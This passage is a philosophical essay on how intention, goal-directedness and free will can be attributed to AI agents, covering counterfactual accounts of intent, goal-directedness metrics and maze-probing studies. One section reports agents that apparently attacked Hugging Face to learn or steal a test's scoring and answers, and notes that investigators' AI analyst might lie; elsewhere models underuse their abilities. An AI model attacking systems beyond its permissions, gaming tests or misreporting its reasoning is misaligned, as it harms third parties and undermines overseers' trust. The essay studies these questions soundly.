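Both definitions have trouble with ends that are also means. In an example of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each and studying at -1, so studying is worth 19 in total. If we guarantee the grades, she also gets the job, and not studying is worth 20. If we guarantee only the job, not studying is worth 10. So by condition 2 she intends to get good grades but does not intend to get the job, which is obviously wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. Guaranteeing the accomplishment and the job without the grades makes not studying worth 20, so she intends both the accomplishment and the job. This repair works, but it requires someone to notice the wrong answer first and then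 change the model.

These definitions may also excuse too much. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a standard legal example in which the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, the deaths of the passengers −50, and going shopping instead 1, so that planting the bomb is worth 50. Going shopping and still getting the payout would be worth 101, which is more than 50, so by these definitions he intends the payout. Going shopping while the passengers died anyway would be worth only −49, so he does not intend their deaths and could truthfully tell a court that killing them was not his aim.

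Under English law, this does not protect him from a murder charge. A jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain and he knew it, which lawyers call oblique intent. On Ashton's definition, an agent that directly intends one outcome obliquely intends a side effect if the probability of the side effect is above some threshold C, either given the action or given that the intended outcome occurs. The second condition covers an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive. But if the owner gets his payout, they are almost certainly dead, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

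By this definition, the parcel machine obliquely intends the noise because the noise is certain. The plane owner also obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton admits is slightly strange. Oblique intent is useful for deciding what agents should answer for, but it doesn't show what their ends are. The plane owner would be glad to hear that everyone had parachuted to safety, as long as the insurers still paid. Their survival would not frustrate him, even though he had obliquely intended their deaths.

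### The agent's own model of the world

What an agent intends depends on how it thinks the world works. Ward et al. and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner both discuss a case of Chisholm's in which a man called Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

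A system's mistakes about causes also affect what it intends. Suppose that in the parcel machine's model, the noise alerts a porter who opens the gate, but the real gate doesn't work that way. According to the model, guaranteeing the noise would also guarantee the delivery, so idling would be worth 10 and pressing the button 9. The machine then intends to make the noise as a means to the delivery. An observer who knows how the gate really works would call the noise a side effect, and would be wrong about what the machine intends.

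Ward and colleagues prove that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome if, in its own model, the outcome would occur whatever it did. The man in Locke's locked room does not know about the lock, so he can intend to remain in the room by staying in his chair. If he learned about the lock, he might be just as happy to stay, but he could no longer intend to keep himself in the room by sitting still. This fits Locke's view that people can will only what they believe to be in their power.

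An agent's model also determines how finely its intentions distinguish between outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. Whoever diverts it intends to hit him but not to kill him if the model treats these as different events, and intends to kill him if the model has only one variable for both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the person surviving. Most people could presumably imagine it, and many would still find "I only intended to hit him" a poor excuse, perhaps because they judge people partly by what those people knew would happen, as the law does with oblique intent.

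### Whether an observer merely ascribes the intention

A sceptic may object that the machine just presses a button and the observer supplies all these intentions. Someone has to choose the variables, the alternatives and the values before the definitions can be applied, and different choices produce different intentions.

The choice of alternatives can matter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values schools and clinics at 1 each. One programme would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and another would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each has an overhead cost of 1. Daniel chooses the first, which has a net value of 8.

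- If the only alternative is doing nothing, we have to guarantee both the schools and the clinics before it is as good as what he did. So he intends to support both.
- If the other programme is also an alternative, guaranteeing the 5 schools is enough, because he could then choose the other programme and get 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. So he intends to support only the schools.

The two verdicts differ because they answer different questions, so the difference isn't arbitrary. If we ask Daniel why he gave money at all, he should mention schools and clinics. If we ask why he chose this programme over the other, he should mention only the schools, since the other would have supported more clinics. We choose which question to ask, but both answers are true and neither depends on our attitude to him. Anscombe's "Why?" often implies a comparison with an alternative, as the second question does, whether we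 ask it about people or machines.

The values are more of a problem. We said that the machine values the delivery at 10 and the noise at 0, but it would also press the button if these values were swapped. To tell which it values, we can arrange for the parcel to arrive anyway. A machine that values the delivery will then stop pressing the button, and a machine that values the noise will carry on. Compagno recommends a similar experiment in which we prevent an effect instead of guaranteeing it. To find out whether athletes train in order to win medals, we could bar some of them from competitions and see whether they train less.

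Ward and colleagues turn this into a behavioural definition of intention, which they also try out on a language model. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it changes what it does when we guarantee that outcome. They prove that this agrees with their original definition for an agent that always adapts optimally and would not press the button if idling were just as good. An observer's claim about the machine's intention can fail such a test, so the intention cannot be whatever the observer says it is.

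But the test is very easy to pass, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. If a stove keeps the room warm, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. But it also leaves the heating off if we hold a lamp to its sensor in a freezing room, and it heats a room that is already warm if we put ice on the sensor. So it would be more accurate to say that the thermostat intends a certain sensor reading. A person who wanted a warm room would notice the ice and remove it. These experiments distinguish that person's end from the thermostat's, but they do not show that the thermostat has an end in more than the thin sense.

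Even if a sophisticated machine has only the ends that people gave it, as some critics will object, it still has ends. A better objection is that tests of behaviour do not show whether anything inside the system represents its end. List could answer that the more varied the circumstances in which an intentional explanation works, the harder it is to believe that nothing inside the system represents its end. This answer is persuasive for a machine that finds new ways to deliver parcels whenever someone blocks the old ones, but much less so for an endgame table.

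How much the objection matters depends on which freedom is in question. To tell whether a jammed gate frustrates a machine, it may be enough to know that the machine keeps looking for other ways to deliver the parcel and stops once the parcel has arrived. But whether the machine is free in forming its will depends on how it came to pursue deliveries. Two machines could pass all these tests in the same way even if they acquired their ends very differently.

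## What tests of AI agents show about the goals they pursue

To infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, we need to know something about its freedom of action. Suppose a delivery robot leaves a parcel on the wrong side of a gate. It may have been unable to work the latch, somebody may have locked the gate, or the robot may not have been trying to deliver the parcel. The failure is evidence about the robot's goal only if we know that it could have got through the gate.

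An agent's success can also mislead us about its goal. If the gate is open and the path slopes down to the recipient's door, the parcel may arrive even if the robot isn't trying to deliver it.

People who test AI agents face the same problems. Many of these agents consist of a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text, connected to tools it can use. Researchers want to measure the agents' goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing a goal explains what they do. Results are hard to compare because, as Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers disagree about what counts as an agent and have no standard set of tests.

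### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the intentional stance to score how goal-directed an agent is. The method starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it would be for the agent. The score measures how much better this function predicts the agent's actions than the assumption that the agent acts at random.

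Since an agent can pursue a goal without being perfect at it, the prediction allows for different levels of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action d in situation s is:

P(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / sum of exp(β × U(d′, s)) over every available action d′

U(d, s) is the expected utility of the action, and β represents how reliably the agent chooses better actions over worse ones. If β is 0, it chooses at random. If β is very large, it almost always chooses the best action. The score, called MEG, uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

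MEG = highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the actions the agent takes. The contributions of several decisions add up.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is log 2, which predicts exactly this behaviour, so the score is:

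(0.8 × log 0.8) + (0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts the mouse's movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give this mouse a negative score instead.

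They prove that an agent always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. This makes sense for something like the sunrise, but it also applies to an agent that is completely blocked. If the gate stays shut whatever the robot does, the robot scores zero for delivering the parcel, even if it spends all day pushing at the gate. MEG can therefore detect a goal only if the agent has some power to achieve it. To find out what the robot is trying to do, we would have to leave the gate unlocked at least some of the time.

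Easy goals cause a different problem. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to avoid a cliff and reach a goal area on a small grid. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score of a perfect agent fell, because it could more easily have succeeded by accident. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted its behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so it seemed to have a narrower goal than the one it was pursuing. Similarly, someone who always uses the nearest branch of a bank may seem attached to that branch. If that branch closed and she went to another without complaint, we would learn that any branch would do.

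MEG is also poor at distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence an outcome only through some intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. If the robot can affect the delivery only by opening the gate, it will score at least as high for opening the gate as for making the delivery. We could distinguish means from ends by guaranteeing an outcome, as Ward and colleagues do.

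The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

A mouse with a keen nose and little appetite might go to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and so might a hungry mouse with a poor nose. Both get a score of 0.19 unless we know what each one smelled.

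### How much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from goal-directedness, which they define as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

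All three results are averages over many attempts. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible two-block tower. The agent can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of around 10 per cent. To estimate how tall a tower the agent is able to build, the researchers separately ask it to find the height of a single block and record how far off it is. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of this size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

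Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three blocks of 6, 8 and 10 cm. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so choosing at random gives 16 cm on average. Suppose that an agent measures single blocks well enough to pick the tallest tower 90 per cent of the time and the middle one otherwise. Its abilities then allow an average of 17.8 cm. When it actually builds towers, it picks the tallest 60 per cent of the time, the middle one 30 per cent and the shortest 10 per cent:

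(0.6 × 18) + (0.3 × 16) + (0.1 × 14) = 17.0 cm

GD = (17.0 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) = 0.56

Now suppose another agent builds identical towers, but measures so badly, even when measuring is its only task, that 17.0 cm is the most its abilities allow. Its score is (17.0 − 16) / (17.0 − 16) = 1. This agent is doing its best and the first is not, even though they perform equally well.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models had to measure blocks and, in harder tasks, divide them into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disruptions during building. Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements,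 and continued without taking them. Telling another Google model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The larger tasks involved longer conversations, but this does not fully explain why the models did worse on them. When Everitt and colleagues took Google's models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task.

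A harder objection is that an agent may be able to do each part of a task but not the whole. As with Austin's golfer, a general skill may not show what an agent could have done on a particular occasion. A model that measures blocks well in isolation might be unable to do so while also planning a tower. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always understood how the steps fitted together, though on some tasks they needed a hint. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. The score can also be too high, because a model that makes little effort even when measuring a single block will seem less able than it is.

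A low score also does not show that an agent has no goals. The test measures only how well the agent pursues the goal in its instructions, and developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly. Such a model might stop measuring because it has this other aim, just as someone running an errand might buy the first acceptable present she sees because she also wants to get home.

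### Judging an agent by its own map

Researchers can also examine an agent's internal representations to find out why it failed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved through mazes one step at a time. The mazes were text grids 7 to 15 squares wide, ranging from no internal walls to as many as possible. The model could see the whole maze, so it did not have to explore or remember where it had been.

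The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

Some mazes also contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Getting the key might be a weak competing goal or just a habit. One could test this by seeing whether the model would take a longer, more awkward route to reach a useless key.

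The researchers then tried to recover the model's representation of the maze from its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving text and producing an answer. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether each square contained the model's current position, the goal, a wall or open space. The probe classified 70 per cent of squares correctly. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, scored 39 per cent on mazes where the first probe scored 76 per cent.

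The resulting maps usually included the correct squares for the model and the goal, but they often marked neighbouring squares as well and showed walls poorly. Even in the largest mazes, the probe's best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average.

Arghal and colleagues used these maps to judge each move by the model's apparent beliefs as well as by the real maze. If the goal is straight ahead but the map shows it slightly to the left, turning left is a mistake in the maze but correct according to the map. The table gives some of their results.

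| Mazes | Moves correct in the real maze | Moves correct on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were correct on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 squares wide** | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| **11 squares wide** | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| **15 squares wide** | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| **Few walls** | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| **As many walls as possible** | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged across the five maze sizes, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves were correct according to its own map. Given that map, we would say that on those moves the model was trying to reach the goal but was mistaken about where things were, whereas from its behaviour alone we might have said that it was not really trying. This fits the view of Ward and colleagues that what an agent intends depends on its own beliefs.

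It is easy to excuse any mistake by inventing a belief that makes it reasonable. Arghal and colleagues avoid this because they trained the probe to reproduce the real maze, not to explain the model's moves. But when a map is wrong, the error may be the probe's rather than the model's. If all the errors were the probe's, there would be no obvious reason for them to match the model's mistakes, although some would match by luck because the model has only four possible moves. The match is also weakest in the mazes with the most walls, where the model struggled most. Nearly two thirds of its wrong moves there were also wrong on the map the probe read from it.

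A more serious gap is that nobody has shown that the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activations to encode a different location for the goal or for the model itself. This changed its moves only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer at points like those where they had read the map had no effect on its moves. Beliefs are supposed to guide action, so the maps are so far only suggestive evidence of what the model believed.

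There was also some evidence of planning. A second probe, using activations recorded before the model began to reason in words, predicted the model's next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing. After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to predict, but the overall map was less accurate, with 60 per cent of squares correct instead of 75. Perhaps reasoning replaces a general picture of the maze with a decision about the next move.

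The study covers one model on one kind of task. When the researchers hid parts of the maze, both GPT-OSS-20B and the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking needlessly retraced their steps and headed for known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left these mazes for future work because they could not tell whether the models lacked the ability or were not pursuing the goal.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that some questions about an agent cannot be answered from its behaviour, however much of it we observe. They assume that the agent always does what is best according to its own model of causes and effects, that its beliefs about the results of its actions are correct in the setting where we observe it, and that we can see how well things turn out by its own standard. Even under these generous assumptions,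 we may be unable to predict what it would do in a new setting.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. We want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that the AI might have. Both fit everything we have observed, but they imply different results for the new patients:

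| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B | What the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed patients, on either model** | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 | B |
| **New patients, if it has the first model** | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | B |
| **New patients, if it has the second model** | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | A |

Observing more of the original patients would not help, because the two models give the same predictions for all of them. To find out which model the AI has, we would have to see what it does with patients who take the second drug, or look inside it.

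Despite these proofs, we can still learn something from an agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which we can rule out at least one choice after a known change, and observing the agent in more settings narrows the possibilities. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not what, we can't rule out any choice. We also can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI intends to be fair in one common sense, which requires it to believe that a person would have fared equally well in a different group.

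We can conclude less if we don't know the agent's end. Suppose the medical AI is pursuing something that merely tends to accompany good health. In the example, if we know what that end is, we can conclude that B's expected value to the AI is at most 0.4 below A's for the new patients, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. If we know only that the AI's substitute goal is met in at least 90 per cent of cases with good outcomes, the limit rises to 0.64. If we know nothing about how that goal is related to good outcomes, the limit rises to 1, so we have learned nothing.

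### Scores for intention and agency

The Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, is meant to help decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. It rates the system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- Purpose: its behaviour serves a stable objective.
- Foresight: it anticipates the consequences of what it does.
- Volition: it starts things itself instead of only following prompts.
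- Temporal commitment: it keeps to its plans over time and despite interruptions.
- Coherence: its means fit its ends from one step to the next.

The overall score is the average of the five. Scores below 1 put a system at level 0, and scores of 3.6 or more put it at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari score only one system, an imaginary tool that drafts contracts for a lawyer. It gets about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, though a slightly lower score would put it at level 2. They describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation, and recognise that raters may disagree and that systems may behave differently during evaluation.

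Temporal commitment is close to what Bratman meant by intention, so the test covers something that MEG and GD largely ignore. However, the average can hide important differences. A system that scores 3 on everything has the same average as one that scores 4, 4, 4 and 3 on the first four dimensions and 0 for coherence, although it is hard to see how a system whose means never fit its ends could be pursuing a purpose at all. The test also combines ability with goal-directedness, since a system may score low on foresight because it can't predict consequences. And it does not identify the system's ends, which may matter more to a supervisor than how persistently the system pursues them.

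In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose measuring agency by empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it expects to observe. An agent whose four actions lead to four different observations has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while one whose actions all lead to the same observation has zero. The researchers used empowerment to distinguish simulated agents with different degrees of agency in a simple T-shaped maze.

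Empowerment is closer to a count of the options an agent believes it has than to a measure of goal-directedness. The man in Locke's locked room thinks he can leave, so he would have as much empowerment as if the door were unlocked. The measure might help explain what an agent attempts, but we would still need to check the agent's actual situation to find out what it can do.

### Choosing between two motives

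METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents seem to have attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's scoring worked, not to steal the test's answers. The two motives are hard to tell apart because either could lead to the same attack. Both might also serve a further goal, such as passing the test.

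The agents' own reasoning is relevant evidence, but investigators cannot take it at face value. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the records, and was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calling the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

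Researchers could get better evidence by running the same agents again in a secure copy of the test, changing one thing each time. If researchers gave them the answers, agents that wanted only the answers would have no reason to attack, but agents that wanted to understand the scoring still would. If researchers explained the scoring instead, only agents that wanted the answers would still have a reason to attack. If agents lost interest in both the answers and the scoring once they were guaranteed a pass, passing was probably their goal. These experiments would work only if the agents believed the researchers, since an agent that suspected a trick might attack anyway.

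Investigators would also need to know what the agents were able to do. If the agents could not get the answers, the fact that they did not take them would be little evidence of whether they wanted them. Mother Jones puts the number of agents at around 1,200, so different agents may have had different motives.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR also wants them to find out how an agent's reasoning developed during an incident and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had much less information in this case. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of events and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days, so their conclusion about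 the motive is best treated as provisional.

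## Whether AI systems choose freely and own what they do

Even if investigators knew exactly what goal the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing, they would not know whether the agents had any freedom in choosing it.

Two imaginary systems show the difference between freedom of action and freedom of choice. A purchasing agent can use a company's bank account, email and web browser. Its goal is to keep the company supplied with paper at the lowest price, and nothing it learns can change that goal. An advisory model has no tools and can only write text, but it can compare its goals, notice that two of them conflict, and give one up.

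Little stops the purchasing agent from doing what it wills, so it has more freedom of action than the advisory model, which can't send a letter even if it decides that somebody should receive one. But the advisory model has more freedom of choice, if what happens inside it amounts to forming a will.

Giving the purchasing agent more permissions would not change this. If it could also drive the company's vans, it could collect the paper itself, but its goal would still be to get paper. It resembles the brainwashed Allison, who could walk out of her front door whenever she wanted. Taking away all its permissions would also leave its goal fixed.

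Most real AI agents resemble the purchasing agent. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) observe that people mostly set the goals of current systems, as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination. The systems are free only in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans, whereas humans also revise their end goals. Still, the purchasing agent seems to make a choice when it orders from one supplier rather than another. Much of the dispute about AI and free will is over whether choosing the means to a goal set by someone else is enough.

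### List's three conditions

List thinks that it can be. He proposes that an AI system has free will if and only if it meets the same three conditions as a person:

1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it can take different courses of action.
3. Causal control: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

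A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three, but a sleepwalker does not. A state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

- If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
- If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would have kept his arm down if he had not intended to vote "yes", and given that intention, he would have raised it even in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his neurons fails the first of these tests, because he would still have voted "yes" if one neuron had fired a moment later.

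Suppose the purchasing agent orders from a supplier because it represents that supplier as the cheapest. It would have ordered from another supplier if it had represented that one as cheaper, and it would have placed the same order if someone had worded the request differently. Its price estimate then controls the order, rather than the precise numbers in the computer's memory. Researchers can test such claims by changing a representation and watching what the system does, as they did in the maze experiments on GPT-OSS-20B.

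List derives the second condition largely from the first. He argues that when we explain what someone did by her beliefs and desires, we assume that she chose among several options. This is not quite right if the options have to be real. The man in Locke's locked room stays because he enjoys the company, and that explains why he stays even though he could not have left. List could reply that the man was able to decide to leave, even though the door was locked. The reply is fair, since List is discussing free will, and the lock affects only freedom of action.

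List does not attribute free will to a chess computer or a thermostat, because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. He would presumably say the same about a purchasing agent that sorted suppliers by price and ordered from the first. But if an agent haggled, compared delivery records and found a new supplier during a strike, an explanation that left out its goals and options might be too long to be useful. List thinks free will comes in degrees, and by his standard this agent could have some, even if its goal remained fixed.

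### Prompts, predictability, consciousness and blame

Many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that robots therefore act in collaborations that people initiate, supervise and manage, rather than on their own. List answers that a system can have free will while it is making choices, just as an animal that hibernates is still an agent. He adds that some systems, such as a military drone that watches a coastline and responds to unforeseen threats, could act for long periods without new instructions.

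This answers only part of the objection, because a prompt usually gives the system a goal as well as starting it. A bear that wakes from hibernation looks for food because it is hungry, without anyone telling it to. To answer the rest, List has to say that a system can choose freely while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it.

List's answer about predictability is more convincing. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink in any restaurant. He still chooses the drink, and they can predict his choice because they understand his reasons. Likewise, an agent that always buys the cheapest paper is not less free because its choice is predictable.

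On List's account, consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts like a person but experiences nothing, could meet all three of his conditions. A purely passive being could have experiences without controlling anything. List acknowledges that some philosophers think agency itself requires consciousness. If they are right, a zombie is not an agent and fails his first condition, so his separation of consciousness from free will depends on a deliberately minimal definition of agency.

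Free will alone does not make a system morally responsible. List thinks responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but they largely lack that capacity, so it would be a mistake to blame them as we blame people.

### Martela's two agents

List offers a framework and does not claim that any existing system has free will. Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, does make that claim. His 2025 paper, whose abstract is reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, discusses Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He argues that the only viable way to explain either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

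Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, explain how the Minecraft agent works:

1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reads a description of the agent's surroundings, possessions and past attempts, and proposes a task.
2. GPT-4 writes a program to carry out the task. The agent runs it, and GPT-4 revises it in response to errors, such as a shortage of planks.
3. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the agent saves the program for later use. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

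Voyager discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. It is natural to say that Voyager collects cactus before iron because it is in a desert and wants something within its abilities. It also seems to meet List's control condition, because if GPT-4 had proposed a different task, it would have written a different program.

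But the instructions for proposing tasks include a first-person sentence that the researchers wrote: "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible." Voyager can give up on diamonds for a while, but it cannot decide that it has discovered enough and build a house instead. It is a good example of a system that chooses its means and sub-goals while somebody else chooses its end. The Spitenik adds less support, because an imaginary drone can't show that any real system meets the conditions.

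Martela says that both agents have "functional" free will, which he distinguishes from "physical" free will, which would require an agent's intentions to alter physical chains of causes. List rejects this distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is inferior. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agency, for people as well as machines, so Voyager doesn't lack a physical kind that people have.

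### Keshet on sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have no free will of the sort that matters for responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can have commitments.
2. Having commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
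4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

"Intentionality" here means being about something, and it is intrinsic if it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she has made a mistake. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's text is like the thermometer's reading.

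The paper's title refers to how models produce text. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet argues that this random selection explains why the same prompt can lead to different answers, but does not make the model the author of any of them.

Voyager's settings support him. A number called the temperature, T, controls how random the selection is. If p is the original probability of a word, its adjusted probability is:

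p^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) over all the possible words

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 gives "sand" a probability of 0.6 and "iron" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it picks "sand" 60 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for proposing tasks, which makes the probability of "sand":

0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) = 0.98

Voyager used a temperature of 0 for everything else, which means the model always takes the most probable word, so chance plays very little part in its apparent choices. If it chooses at all, it does so in the calculation that makes "sand" more probable than "iron" in a desert, and that calculation is the same whether or not anyone samples from the result. Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but someone can think that models choose without thinking that they do it by sampling.

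Keshet's argument therefore depends on his description of the calculation as a statistical mapping from inputs to outputs that involves no evaluation of reasons. List would answer that neurons firing can also be described without mentioning reasons, yet people evaluate reasons. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he needs to explain why a brain can provide that basis and a network of this kind cannot. He relies on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding and on Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols need some connection to the world. Harnad's argument is strong against a model that has only read text but weaker against an agent whose programs fail in Minecraft when a plank is missing, although Minecraft is a small world.

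Keshet also says that training rewards only the prediction of the next word in human text. This leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now commonly use, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. So we can't infer what models do solely from their initial training to predict text, though this doesn't show that they understand anything.

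Keshet's best example concerns promises. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either claim as binding. People contradict themselves too, but someone who has made a promise can usually recognise later that she has broken it. If a model reliably acted on what it had said, even when this hindered its other goals, and corrected itself when it failed, we would have some reason to call this a commitment. Keshet could reply that the model was only simulating commitment, but then no behaviour could count against his view. *Interrogating artificial agency* recommends using evidence about a system's architecture and its behaviour, which seems more reasonable than relying on either alone.

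Keshet's conditions would exclude infants and some people with severe dementia, but few of us hold them morally responsible, so this is no objection to his view. A harder case is someone with profound amnesia, who may forget a promise within minutes but can still own what she is doing now. Likewise, a model's forgetting one conversation when it begins another does not by itself show that it owns none of its actions.

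### Revising ultimate ends

A 2026 critique of List from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, accepts his three conditions as necessary but denies that they are sufficient. It distinguishes three levels:

1. Functional autonomy: the system pursues fixed ends flexibly, without people intervening as it goes.
2. Strong free will: the system can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values.
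3. Moral responsibility: the system is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on reasons, so it makes sense to praise or blame it.

The purchasing agent is at the first level. The advisory model seems to reach the second, but according to the critique, revising goals in light of values requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret, so no current AI system gets beyond the first level.

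The critique is wrong that List treats talk of goals and beliefs as a convenient summary with no causal role, since his third condition requires intentional states to be causes. The critique also warns that developers will escape blame by saying "the system decided, not us". That risk is a good reason to be careful about announcing that a machine has free will, but it is not evidence that the machine lacks it.

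The point about ends is more important. Kane argued that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. According to the critique, it follows that a goal written by a developer does not originate in the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. List replies that nobody controls everything that formed them, so this standard would exclude everyone. But the critique requires only that a system be *able* to revise its ends, and many people seem to have that ability whatever caused their original ends. A father who has lived for his career may decide, when his child falls ill, that his career matters much less than he thought.

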